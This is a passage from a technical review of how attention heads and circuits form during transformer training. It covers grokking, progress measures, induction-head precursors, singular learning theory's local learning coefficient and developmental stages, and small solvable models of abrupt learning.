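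Comparing individual heads across runs is harder still, because the third head in a layer in one run may have the same function as the seventh in another. Averaging heads by position would therefore mix different functions. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, instead matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller models. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. So some middle-layer heads have no close counterpart to average with, at least by the end of training.

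Most head studies have too few runs to detect much of this variation. Olsson and colleagues had one run per model, as did Xu, and Aoyama and colleagues used one seed for most configurations. In PolyPythias, two of the ten runs at the largest model size had loss spikes and ended with unusually poor scores. A researcher who picked one of those ten runs at random would have had an 80% chance of picking neither, and one who picked three would have had a 47% chance.

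## Progress measures and gradual change before the jump

Even when a sensible metric rises abruptly in a single run with dense checkpoints, the rise can follow a long period of change that the metric doesn't show. Researchers look for that change with progress measures, which are quantities that move steadily while a mechanism forms and before behaviour visibly changes. The idea comes from small networks trained on logic puzzles and arithmetic.

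### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near a million. They used the word "grokking" for this kind of generalization, which comes long after a network has memorized its training data.

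Grokking looks sudden partly because the plot has a logarithmic time axis. If the rise began at 100,000 steps and ended near a million, it would have taken about nine times as long as all the training before it. The long delay is more surprising, and it depends heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and held-out parts of the table rose more or less together.

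### Hidden progress in learning parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the term "progress measure" in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), a study of sparse parities. Each input is a string of n values, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, which the network has to identify. Partial knowledge doesn't help, because the product of any wrong set of values is uncorrelated with the label, even if only one value in the set is wrong. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

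Many kinds of networks solved the task, and nearly all their error curves had a long plateau followed by a rapid fall. Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that training was not searching at random for the right set, although a random search would produce the same shape. Random search sometimes succeeds early by luck, but none of a million runs of one configuration finished far ahead of the median. The time a run took also depended mainly on its initial weights, not on the random order of the data. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually, and this growth distinguished these runs from training on noise. The gradient is slightly different from the start for the relevant positions, and training amplifies that difference.

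For a simplified network, they proved that a long plateau can coexist with continual growth inside. The inputs come in k groups with one relevant input in each, and the network multiplies together k weighted sums, one per group. If all weights start at 1, only the weight w on each relevant input changes, and it follows

dw/dt = w^(k−1), which for k = 3 gives w = 1/(1 − t).

The error stays close to 50% until w is large enough to stand out against the other inputs in its group, whose random sum grows with the square root of their number. Treating that sum as normally distributed gives these figures for k = 3:

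| Inputs per group | w when error reaches 49% | Fall from 49% to 1% error, divided by the time before it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 0.03 |

With 1,000 inputs per group, the relevant weights grow elevenfold before the error drops one point below chance. As the groups get larger, the drop in error approaches a true step. So hidden progress doesn't rule out a change that becomes singular in a limit, and here both follow from the same equation.

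The value of w also grows very unevenly. It only doubles in the first half of the time and then accelerates, so some of the suddenness is in the weights themselves. Plotting 1 − 1/w instead would give a straight line, because 1 − 1/w equals t.

### Modular addition taken apart

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a grokking network computes and used that to design their measures. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and applied weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. The network soon fitted its training pairs perfectly, but test accuracy rose towards 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, each a single update on the whole training set.

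The finished network adds by rotating around circles:

1. It turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, which places the number on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the layer after them combine the two inputs using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score, the sum over the frequencies of cos(w(a + b − c)).

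A full turn around the circle ends where it started, so the remainder comes out automatically. Every cosine in the sum equals 1 at the right answer. The network used five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Using several widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one. The calculated scores are 1 and 0.998 with one frequency, and 5 and about 2.6 with these five weighted equally.

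When Nanda and colleagues checked this account, they found that sums of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one key frequency from the output greatly increased the loss, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.

They then applied two measures to earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the output, so a low value means the addition circuit works by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs, so a low value means it can still answer those pairs from memory.

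| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network moved from memorized answers to the addition circuit while its training and test losses stayed flat. Test performance improved only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized solution, which needed larger weights than the circuit did. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is the gradual strengthening of a circuit followed by the removal of the memorized solution, rather than a sudden shift.

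The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The circuit clearly grew during the plateau, but the inside of the network also changed faster at the jump. The restricted loss curve bent when the test loss began to drop, and during cleanup the sum of squared weights fell sharply and the weights became concentrated on the key frequencies much faster than before. Cleanup lasted 4,600 epochs, about half as long as all the training before it. When the network had enough data to generalize without a delay, training and test loss still both fell sharply, so clearing out memorized answers can't be the only cause of the sudden drops.

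### Later theory and criticism

Other researchers have found grokking in settings where this account doesn't obviously apply. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this finding to induce grokking on images, language and molecules and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which has no attention heads or layers to form a circuit. These results are consistent with the analysis of the addition network, but they suggest that delayed generalization has a more general cause than competition between two circuits.

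In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that existing measures describe properties of networks already shaped by weight decay, without proof that those properties are necessary. In their theory, generalization depends on how evenly the network spaces its internal vectors for the numbers and on which examples are in the training set. They propose a much simpler measure, the average distance between the vectors for neighbouring numbers, and report that it changes almost exactly as the test loss does. The measure is easy to compute, but it gives no advance warning because it changes at the same time as the test loss.

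*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) presents measures that reveal hidden progress on several tasks without task-specific analysis. The paper concedes that these measures are harder to interpret than those tied to a known algorithm. Measures for attention heads involve the same trade-off between generality and ease of interpretation.

### Early signs of induction heads

Language models differ from grokking networks in dataset size, weight decay and how often they are trained on each example. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative conclusions from grokking networks apply to language models. Researchers can still use the same strategy on language models, which is to find the finished mechanism and then look for its parts in earlier checkpoints.

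The induction circuit depends on composition between heads, the degree to which a second-layer head reads from the directions that a first-layer head writes to. Hoogland and colleagues measured this composition during the training of a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. The heads that later became previous-token and induction heads began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, at least 2,000 steps before the induction heads' prefix-matching scores rose, which happened between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit come before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns.

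That conclusion can only apply to the circuit's own outputs and patterns, because the model changed in other ways during the same period. It learned common phrases of three and four tokens, and some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token. The early composition may therefore have been useful for something else first, with the induction circuit forming later from the same parts. Hoogland and colleagues also identified the circuit's first-layer heads in hindsight, by their composition scores. Those scores would be expected to rise at some point, so only how early they rose is informative.

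Xu used a measure that doesn't depend on knowing the circuit. The model reads 2,000 random sequences in which a token A reappears after an earlier A B, and Xu records what each head outputs at the second A. The spectral spread is the effective number of directions these outputs vary in. It is 1 if they all lie along one line and higher if the head's output varies in many ways from one sequence to the next. For the head in Pythia 1B that ends up as the strongest induction head, it changed as follows:

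| Tokens (billions) | Spectral spread | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 299.9 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The spread had risen tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, when the head's attention to the right position was still below the baseline. Xu compares this point with the checkpoint at 6.29 billion tokens and describes a twelvefold lead. But in Xu's separate check, one head had already passed the threshold by 2.1 billion tokens. If that was the same head, the lead was at most fourfold.

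The spread is an early sign, but it didn't change gradually. It jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, halved, and then more than tripled. In this head, one abrupt change came before another, whereas the argument from hidden progress depends on gradual change before the jump.

The spread isn't specific to induction either. Xu found that it rises two to four checkpoints before heads become attention sinks, but at the same checkpoint where previous-token heads form. Xu presents it as a general sign of specialization and uses a separate test to find out what a head specializes in. That test is necessary because, as the table shows, the spread was about the same at 0.54 billion tokens, when the head did no induction, as at the end of training, when it was the model's best induction head.

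### Two readings of a gradual precursor

If a good progress measure rises steadily before induction heads appear, there are two ways to interpret it. The mechanism may develop at an even pace, with only the plotted metric changing suddenly because it responds late and steeply, as in the mirage argument. Or the steady build-up may cause a real transition, as steady heating causes ice to melt.

Gradual change before the jump can't show whether attention heads emerge in a phase transition or only appear to because of how they are measured, since we would expect it in either case. If a block of ice and a block of glass are heated at the same steady rate, both warm smoothly at first, but the ice then melts at a definite temperature while the glass softens over a wide range. Someone who had only the earlier temperature readings couldn't tell which block would melt sharply. The tests from catastrophe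 theory even require the control variable to change continuously.

A transition can therefore be real even if something changed gradually first. The gradual change does rule out the idea that nothing was happening during the plateau. It can also strengthen the case that the transition is real, because a measure built from the mechanism shows that the mechanism exists and grows.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, give an example of gradual change followed by a jump. Their networks learn from data produced by a simple "teacher" function. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and the teacher's, and the control parameter combines the amount of data, the noise and the size of the network. At first the network adapts smoothly. All neurons fluctuate around zero overlap, and their fluctuations in the teacher's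 direction grow. At a critical value of the control parameter (about 30.2 in one of their examples), a second state with nearly full overlap becomes equally favourable, and some neurons move to it while others don't. In the limit of infinite size, this is a first-order transition in the strict sense.

Rubin and colleagues study networks that have settled, and they vary the data, noise or width instead of the training time, so their result doesn't show that grokking during a training run is such a transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that the literature hasn't agreed on what kind of transition grokking would be, and that some researchers compare it to the slow relaxation of a glass instead. It proposes to settle this by varying system size, measuring the internal representation, and ruling out a smooth crossover before asking about the order of the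 transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that describing a change as a phase transition is meaningful only with an order parameter that tracks an internal mechanism, not just final accuracy.

The two readings make different predictions about what happens during the jump. If only the outer metric changes suddenly, the outer score should be a fixed function of the inner quantity, and the inner quantity should not speed up during the jump. Plotting one against the other for several runs would test the first prediction. Nanda and colleagues' network contradicts the second, since several inner measures sped up during cleanup. Xu's spread contradicts the first, because a spread of about 28 occurred with a selectivity of 0.2 at one time and 182 at another.

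Composition between heads is a more promising candidate. If it grew steadily while prefix matching rose steeply, the multiplication of query and key and the softmax might explain the steep rise without any abrupt underlying change. Hoogland and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, but the order of events alone doesn't establish it.

### What a progress measure can get wrong

Most progress measures are defined using the mechanism found in the finished network. Someone watching the addition network at epoch 3,000 could not have computed its restricted loss without knowing which five of the 56 possible frequencies would matter, a choice among 3.8 million sets. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. That requires much less hindsight, but it gave less warning than restricted loss, since it stayed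 flat early on and rose sharply only during cleanup, as test loss improved.

A measure designed in hindsight can still be accurate. The restricted loss at epoch 3,000 describes the network at that epoch, no matter when someone computes it. But a measure designed around the finished circuit leaves out anything that competed with that circuit and lost, such as the early induction heads that later took on other functions.

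A more serious problem is that researchers look for a quantity that rises early and smoothly, and they can choose from thousands in a network. If each of 50 candidates had a 10% chance of rising before the jump by coincidence, at least one would do so 99% of the time. A quantity with a real connection to the mechanism can also be rescaled until it looks gradual, as with 1 − 1/w for parities. Even the number of training steps rises smoothly before every transition. Nanda and colleagues therefore also require a progress measure to be causally linked to the change.

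A measure may also track a precondition for the head instead of the head itself. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, information about token positions became important during the same period that the heads began to compose. A previous-token head needs this information, so growing use of it could reliably precede induction heads without showing how suddenly they formed. In the addition network, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, but weight decay can shrink weights in a network that never generalizes.

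Barak and colleagues' comparison with training on noise is a good model for dealing with this. A researcher could train the same two-layer model on text in which pairs of tokens rarely recur. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads don't form on such text. If composition still rises, the rise reflects a more general stage of learning.

### Fixing the measure in advance

Barak and colleagues originally defined progress measures as quantities that predict when training will succeed. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures can't predict this timing, because they have no theory of how far the circuit must grow before the test loss drops. Barez and colleagues find the same weakness across the field, where nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective.

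To make a prediction, a researcher has to fix the formula, the threshold and the time axis before looking at the test runs. For induction heads, the measure could be the highest composition score between any first-layer and second-layer heads, which can be computed without knowing which heads will end up in the circuit. The researcher would set the threshold on a few runs, then record a forecast for each new run while its prefix-matching scores were still low. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* already reports forecasts of induction heads in individual runs, so this standard is realistic.

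The new runs should include some in which the heads never form, because a measure that rises in every run, whether or not a capability follows, is no use for monitoring. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) examines whether restricted and excluded measures give advance warning on another task, using four runs that clearly grok. Such runs can show late or missing warnings but not false alarms.

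Choosing the measure before seeing the results also makes the shape of its curve informative. If composition grew evenly while prefix matching rose steeply, in run after run, that would be good evidence that the steepness comes from later steps of the computation. If composition sped up at the same time, the abrupt change would extend to composition too. To find out whether early composition causes the later rise, researchers have to alter it during training and see whether the heads still appear at the usual time.

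## Developmental stages in singular learning theory

Composition scores are useful only if you already know that the induction circuit joins two heads in different layers. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry, provides a measure that can be used without knowing the mechanism. It tracks how freely a model's weights can vary without raising the loss. Hoogland and colleagues used this measure to divide the training of a small transformer into five stages, and induction heads form in the fourth.

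The theory also has a precise account of phase transitions, but it doesn't settle whether heads emerge in one, because those transitions happen as the amount of data grows. The stages of a training run are stretches between pauses, and they need not contain any sudden change.

### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

Many changes to a network's weights have no effect on what it computes. If the final matrix of an attention head is zero, for example, the head's queries, keys and values can be anything, because none of its output reaches the rest of the network. Once the head has a function, fewer changes to those weights leave the network's computation the same. The loss is degenerate at a given set of weights if some small changes to those weights leave the loss exactly or almost unchanged.

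The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures degeneracy through the volume of low-loss weights. Start from weights w* at a local minimum of the loss, and take all nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks, so does the volume V that these weights fill. In the simplest case,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The general formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) A single weight w with its minimum at zero shows what λ measures:

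| Loss near the minimum | Width of the low-loss region at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| w has no effect | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |

When weights affect the loss separately, their contributions to the LLC add up. A loss that is quadratic in all d weights has an LLC of d/2, and each weight that stops affecting the loss lowers it by 1/2. The first two rows have the same LLC although one valley is ten times narrower, so the LLC doesn't measure how steep a valley is. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the LLC as the number of extra bits it takes to halve an error that is already small. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that its weights need little precision.

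With millions of weights, nobody can compute the volume directly. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights and measure how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ · [average loss of nearby weights − loss at w*]

Here n is the number of training examples, and β controls the size of the disturbance, with smaller values allowing larger rises in the loss. The nearby weights w come from a distribution proportional to

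exp(−nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · |w − w*|²),

so weights with a low loss are more likely, and γ keeps the sample close to w*.

The one-weight example shows why this works. If the loss is a · w^k for an even k, and γ is negligible, the average loss over this distribution is 1/(k · nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/k, whatever the steepness a. This is 1/2 for a quadratic loss and 1/4 for a quartic one.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The sampler starts at w* and takes many small steps, each combining the gradient on a random batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. Hoogland and colleagues ran the sampler 20 times, for 200 steps each, at every checkpoint of their two-layer language model.

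### Phase transitions in the amount of data

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities as data come in. After n examples, the probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the solution's loss. The first term grows faster than the second, so simple solutions (low λ) are most probable when there are few examples and accurate ones (low L) when there are many.

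Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A and an LLC 10 higher. B takes over when its advantage in loss outweighs its extra complexity:

0.01 · n = 10 · ln n, which gives n ≈ 9,100.

B's probability rises quickly but smoothly. The odds in favour of B are e^(0.01n − 10 ln n), so its probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 8,870 and 9,360 examples, a range of about 5% of the critical number. If the differences in loss and LLC were both 100 times as large, the critical number would be the same, but the rise would span only about 0.05% of it. In the limit of infinite differences, the rise becomes a jump, which makes this a first-order transition in the strict sense, with the number of examples as the control parameter.

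*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tested the formula on a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs from those numbers. The network represents each input by an arrow in the plane, and in many of its solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The pentagon solution represents only five of the six inputs, while the hexagon solution represents all of them.

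| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The difference in LLC comes from three weights: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and a bias. They can vary freely in the pentagon but not in the hexagon, where each adds 1/2 to the LLC.

With a constant added for the learner's initial preference for small weights, the formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled the Bayesian learner's weights at many dataset sizes and found the switch between 600 and 700. The match is good, especially since the formula is exact only as n goes to infinity.

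But the switch isn't very sudden. By the same formula, the hexagon's probability relative to the pentagon's goes from 10% to 90% over about 240 examples, or 40% of the critical number. Chen, Lau and colleagues call it a phase transition because the order of the two solutions' free energies reverses, which can happen at any speed.

### From data to training time

Gradient descent updates a single set of weights step by step. To apply the Bayesian account of transitions to a training run, a researcher has to assume that training lingers near the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior, that gradient steps can get from one solution to the next, and that training time can stand in for the amount of data.

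The toy network supports the first assumption. Chen, Lau and colleagues trained it by gradient descent and found that the loss plateaued at values matching the known polygon solutions. When the loss dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC jumped, as expected if the network were becoming more complex as it became more accurate.

The second assumption failed for the best-established transition. Gradient descent never went from pentagon to hexagon, although the networks had 1,000 training examples, enough to make the hexagon the more probable solution. Chen, Lau and colleagues suggest that this transition may be too rare to observe. In general, two solutions can be far apart, or a region of high loss can separate them. Even in an experiment designed to encourage transitions, where every run started near a high-loss solution, most of the 30 runs showed no transition.

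The same experiments show that training time and dataset size are different variables. Each dataset stayed at 1,000 examples, so when a network changed solutions, added data could not have been the cause. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, where the training set is also fixed. The analogy between time and data is closer for language models, which usually see each text once, so the number of examples grows with every step. But a network in mid-training still hasn't settled, so the data-driven transitions that Catteau and colleagues derive for attention heads don't carry over directly to training curves.

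Chen, Lau and colleagues accept that neither kind of transition implies the other. They propose a weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart between the same two solutions. The main condition is that the LLC rises when the loss falls. If the later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, its free energy is lower at every n, so there is no n at which it takes over. Of the eight kinds of transition they saw in training, six probably have a Bayesian counterpart, and the analysis of the other two was inconclusive.

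### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues present their stages as an analogy to this Bayesian process. Their main model, the one in which they measured composition, has two layers with eight heads each. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, and did most of their analysis on every tenth checkpoint.

To find the stages, they smoothed the curve of estimated LLCs, computed its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to it. They then looked for changes in the model's predictions and attention heads that matched the stages.

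| Stage | Steps | Main change | Length divided by training before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one | – |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions, learns common phrases | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form | 0.31 |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | 1.0 |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | None found | 1.9 |

Stage 4 runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, which overlaps the 1 to 3 billion token window that Olsson and colleagues gave for their small models.

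Some changes fit the stage boundaries closely. The model came nearest to predicting from the current token alone at around step 900, and removing its information about token positions made no difference until then. Other changes cross a boundary. The scores of the two previous-token heads kept rising through stage 4, so these heads were still developing when stage 3 ended. Because the five stages cover the whole run, every change has to fall in one of them, so a match is informative only if the change starts or stops near a boundary.

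### Pauses without jumps

A boundary marks a moment when the LLC has stopped changing, regardless of how fast it changes between boundaries. The procedure would divide the curve t + sin t into stages because it levels off once in every cycle, even though it never changes suddenly. The procedure would also miss a real jump in a curve that rises steadily before and after the jump, because such a curve never levels off.

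The stage lengths in the table confirm that a stage can be slow. Stage 4 took as long as all the training before it, and stage 2 took six times as long as the training before it. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to do linear regression from examples in its context. It learned to do this in a stage that ran from step 1,000 to step 40,000, which is 39 times as long as the training before it. The heads may have changed faster than the stages that contain them, but checking this requires the heads' own scores.

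Hoogland and colleagues expect changes to be more gradual in larger models, but they think brief pauses would still separate these changes. A large model could therefore have clear stages without any abrupt change.

The third stage is a problem for the theory because the LLC falls while the previous-token heads form. If the loss is falling too, as it normally does during training, the later weights have the lower free energy at every n. The stage therefore fails the main condition for a Bayesian counterpart. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but a Bayesian learner would then have favoured the simpler solution from the start, with no transition. They call a full account of these stages an open problem.

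In the regression model, the LLC fell during two long stages, while many weights in the normalization layers shrank to zero. Once those weights are zero, some weights in the next layer can vary without changing the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this freedom explains part of the fall, but they found no equally clear cause for the fall in the language model.

The fall isn't specific to the induction circuit either. They also trained a one-layer model, which cannot form the circuit, and its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a noticeable bump in its loss. Olsson and colleagues reported no bump in one-layer models, but they could easily have missed one that early, because step 900 is only about 90 million tokens into training and their checkpoints were about 50 million tokens apart. The later bump in their two-layer models still has no equivalent in one-layer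 models, so their comparison of the two holds for the window in which induction heads form.

### LLC curves for individual heads

The LLC of a whole model is a single number for all its heads together. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured each head separately by varying its weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. They applied this "weight-refined" LLC to the 16 heads of the same two-layer model.

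The heads' curves start out similar and gradually diverge. By the end of training, heads of the same type have curves with similar heights, shapes and turning points. The model has two previous-token heads, two induction heads, one head that attends mainly to the current token, and eleven "multigram" heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps between the tokens. In the second layer, multigram heads with a higher LLC tend to have memorized more sequences. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets, have a lower LLC.

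To check that the curves reflect what the heads do, Wang and colleagues identified the heads' types separately, by removing each head and seeing which predictions got worse. They then grouped the curves with four clustering algorithms. In the second layer, all four separated the two induction heads from the six others. Picking two of the eight heads at random would have a 1 in 28 chance of producing this split. In the first layer, the grouping was less tidy, and one multigram head was initially grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads.

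The clustering is limited as evidence because Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking at the curves, and because those curves included measurements on computer code, where repeated names and syntax make induction especially useful. Groups fitted to this run also correctly sorted all but a few heads from three new runs, which is a better test.

Computing the LLC on a particular kind of text gives a "data-refined" LLC, which tests for specialization. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Removing that head mainly damaged predictions involving punctuation and special characters. The two heads had therefore come to handle different patterns, which their prefix-matching scores alone would not show.

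These heads also formed at different times. One head's curve on code reached its turning points several thousand steps before the other's. Wang and colleagues confirmed the order by removing each head in turn and tracking how in-context learning developed with the other one alone. Stage 4, which lasts 8,500 steps, may therefore combine two shorter events. Averaging over heads can stretch a transition in the same way, so the length of a stage is not necessarily the time one head needs to form.

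At step 8,500, the heads that would become previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict simple sequences. Other functions moved between layers. For example, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" at step 8,500, but a second-layer head had taken over this function by the end of training.

This reorganization may help explain why the LLC falls in stage 3. Wang and colleagues measured how much information each head held about simple sequences, using a one-layer model's predictions as the data. In the first layer's multigram heads, the amount began to fall during stage 3. Wang and colleagues think these heads forget some simple sequences as they begin to pass information to second-layer heads and work with them on harder patterns, such as nested brackets. The timing fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that the forgetting caused the fall in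 the whole model's LLC.

More recent work applies the LLC to other tasks. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses it as the main tool to track how transformers learn to sort lists. *Patterning* (2026) pairs it with "susceptibilities", which connect a model's internal structure to its training data.

### How reliable the curves are

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps, and whose theoretical values are known. It recovered those values accurately in networks of up to 100 million weights. No exact values are known for transformers, and the mathematics is still far from providing them. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds, even for much simpler networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional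 Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampling method is not guaranteed to converge, and that its settings are demanding to calibrate when the true value is unknown.

Wang and colleagues think the estimates at least put heads in the right order. That would be enough to locate a peak or a trough, which depends only on whether neighbouring checkpoints are higher or lower, but a free energy calculation like the one for the pentagon and hexagon requires actual values.

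A second difficulty is that the theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a model partway through training is usually not at one. The sampler can then move to weights with a lower loss and return an estimate that is too low. In the toy network, some estimates were negative, although their order was still right. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by keeping the sampler close to the checkpoint, but have no theoretical explanation for why this works. If heads form while the weights are moving quickly between solutions, the estimates are least justified during that period.

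The sampler also explores a much wider region than the LLC's definition suggests. In theory, nβ should be set to n/log n, which is about 324,000 for the model's 5 million training sequences. Hoogland and colleagues used about 22 for practical reasons. At that setting, an LLC estimate of 22 means that the sampled weights have an average loss one nat above the checkpoint's, whereas the LLC is defined in terms of vanishingly small increases in loss. The curve can still be a useful progress measure, but it is only loosely connected to the free energy formula.

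Hoogland and colleagues list other choices that affect the stage boundaries: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time axis, and how close to zero the slope must be. The time axis matters only where the curve slows without turning, because the slope at peaks and troughs is zero on any axis. In logarithmic time, a slowdown at step 17,000 counts as a boundary only if its slope per step is about 19 times smaller than would be needed at step 900.

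Stage 3 is the most sensitive to these choices. When Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement with nβ at 30, the fall in the LLC moved to between steps 5,500 and 8,000 on some kinds of text and flattened out on others. A shift of 1,000 steps is large for a stage that lasts 2,000. They attribute these differences to the estimator's settings.

Training more models gave mixed results. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five of their runs, though the last stage split further in three. Wang and colleagues report that some of their runs had no third stage, although the LLCs of the multigram heads always began to fall after stage 2. The two papers used different estimator settings, which may account for the disagreement. Some of Wang and colleagues' runs also ended with one previous-token head and one induction head instead of two of each.

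Comparing the LLC with the Hessian is a more independent check. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its trace measures the total curvature at a single set of weights. The LLC estimate uses gradients at many nearby sets of weights, so the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes. In the regression model, Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues take this as evidence that the LLC is more sensitive, but it could also mean that some boundaries are specific to the LLC.

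In the language model, the trend in the Hessian trace changed at about steps 900 and 8,500, but the trace didn't distinguish stage 2 from stage 3, and it kept rising after stage 4, when the LLC had mostly levelled off. The boundary at step 900 has the best support, because the one-layer model's behaviour also changed in the same way at that checkpoint. The Hessian gives some independent support for the start of induction-head formation at step 8,500, but none for the boundary at step 6,500, where the previous-token heads are supposed to begin forming. That boundary is also missing from some runs.

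## Solvable models of head specialization

The stages in the LLC curve come from noisy estimates on networks of a few sizes. A solvable model avoids both limitations because its network and task are so simple that a few equations describe what the network learns, often in the limit of infinite size. Experiments on finite networks can't show whether a curve becomes singular in that limit. Theorists can check this in a solvable model, but the answer holds only for that model.

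### Small models of an induction head

Some models reduce the two-head induction circuit to a few parameters. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, started from a real network with two attention layers, one head in each, and a small classifier on top. The network read eight items, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth item from the same class as one of the eight. Reddy tested it on classes it had never seen, so it could succeed only by finding the matching item in the context and copying its label.

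Accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped to 100%. In the slow phase, the network learned to guess among the eight labels it had just read instead of all 32, which raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. In all six runs, the two attention patterns of the induction circuit appeared only at the jump.

Reddy then replaced the attention layers with formulas containing three trainable numbers. These numbers set how strongly tokens attend to the previous token, how strongly the last item attends to tokens whose predecessor matches it, and how much more it attends to labels than to items. The jump remained even with the third number fixed at zero, so the circuit can form without the network first learning to attend to labels in general. Reddy attributes the jump to three nested scores that are learned one after another, each depending nonlinearly on the one inside it.

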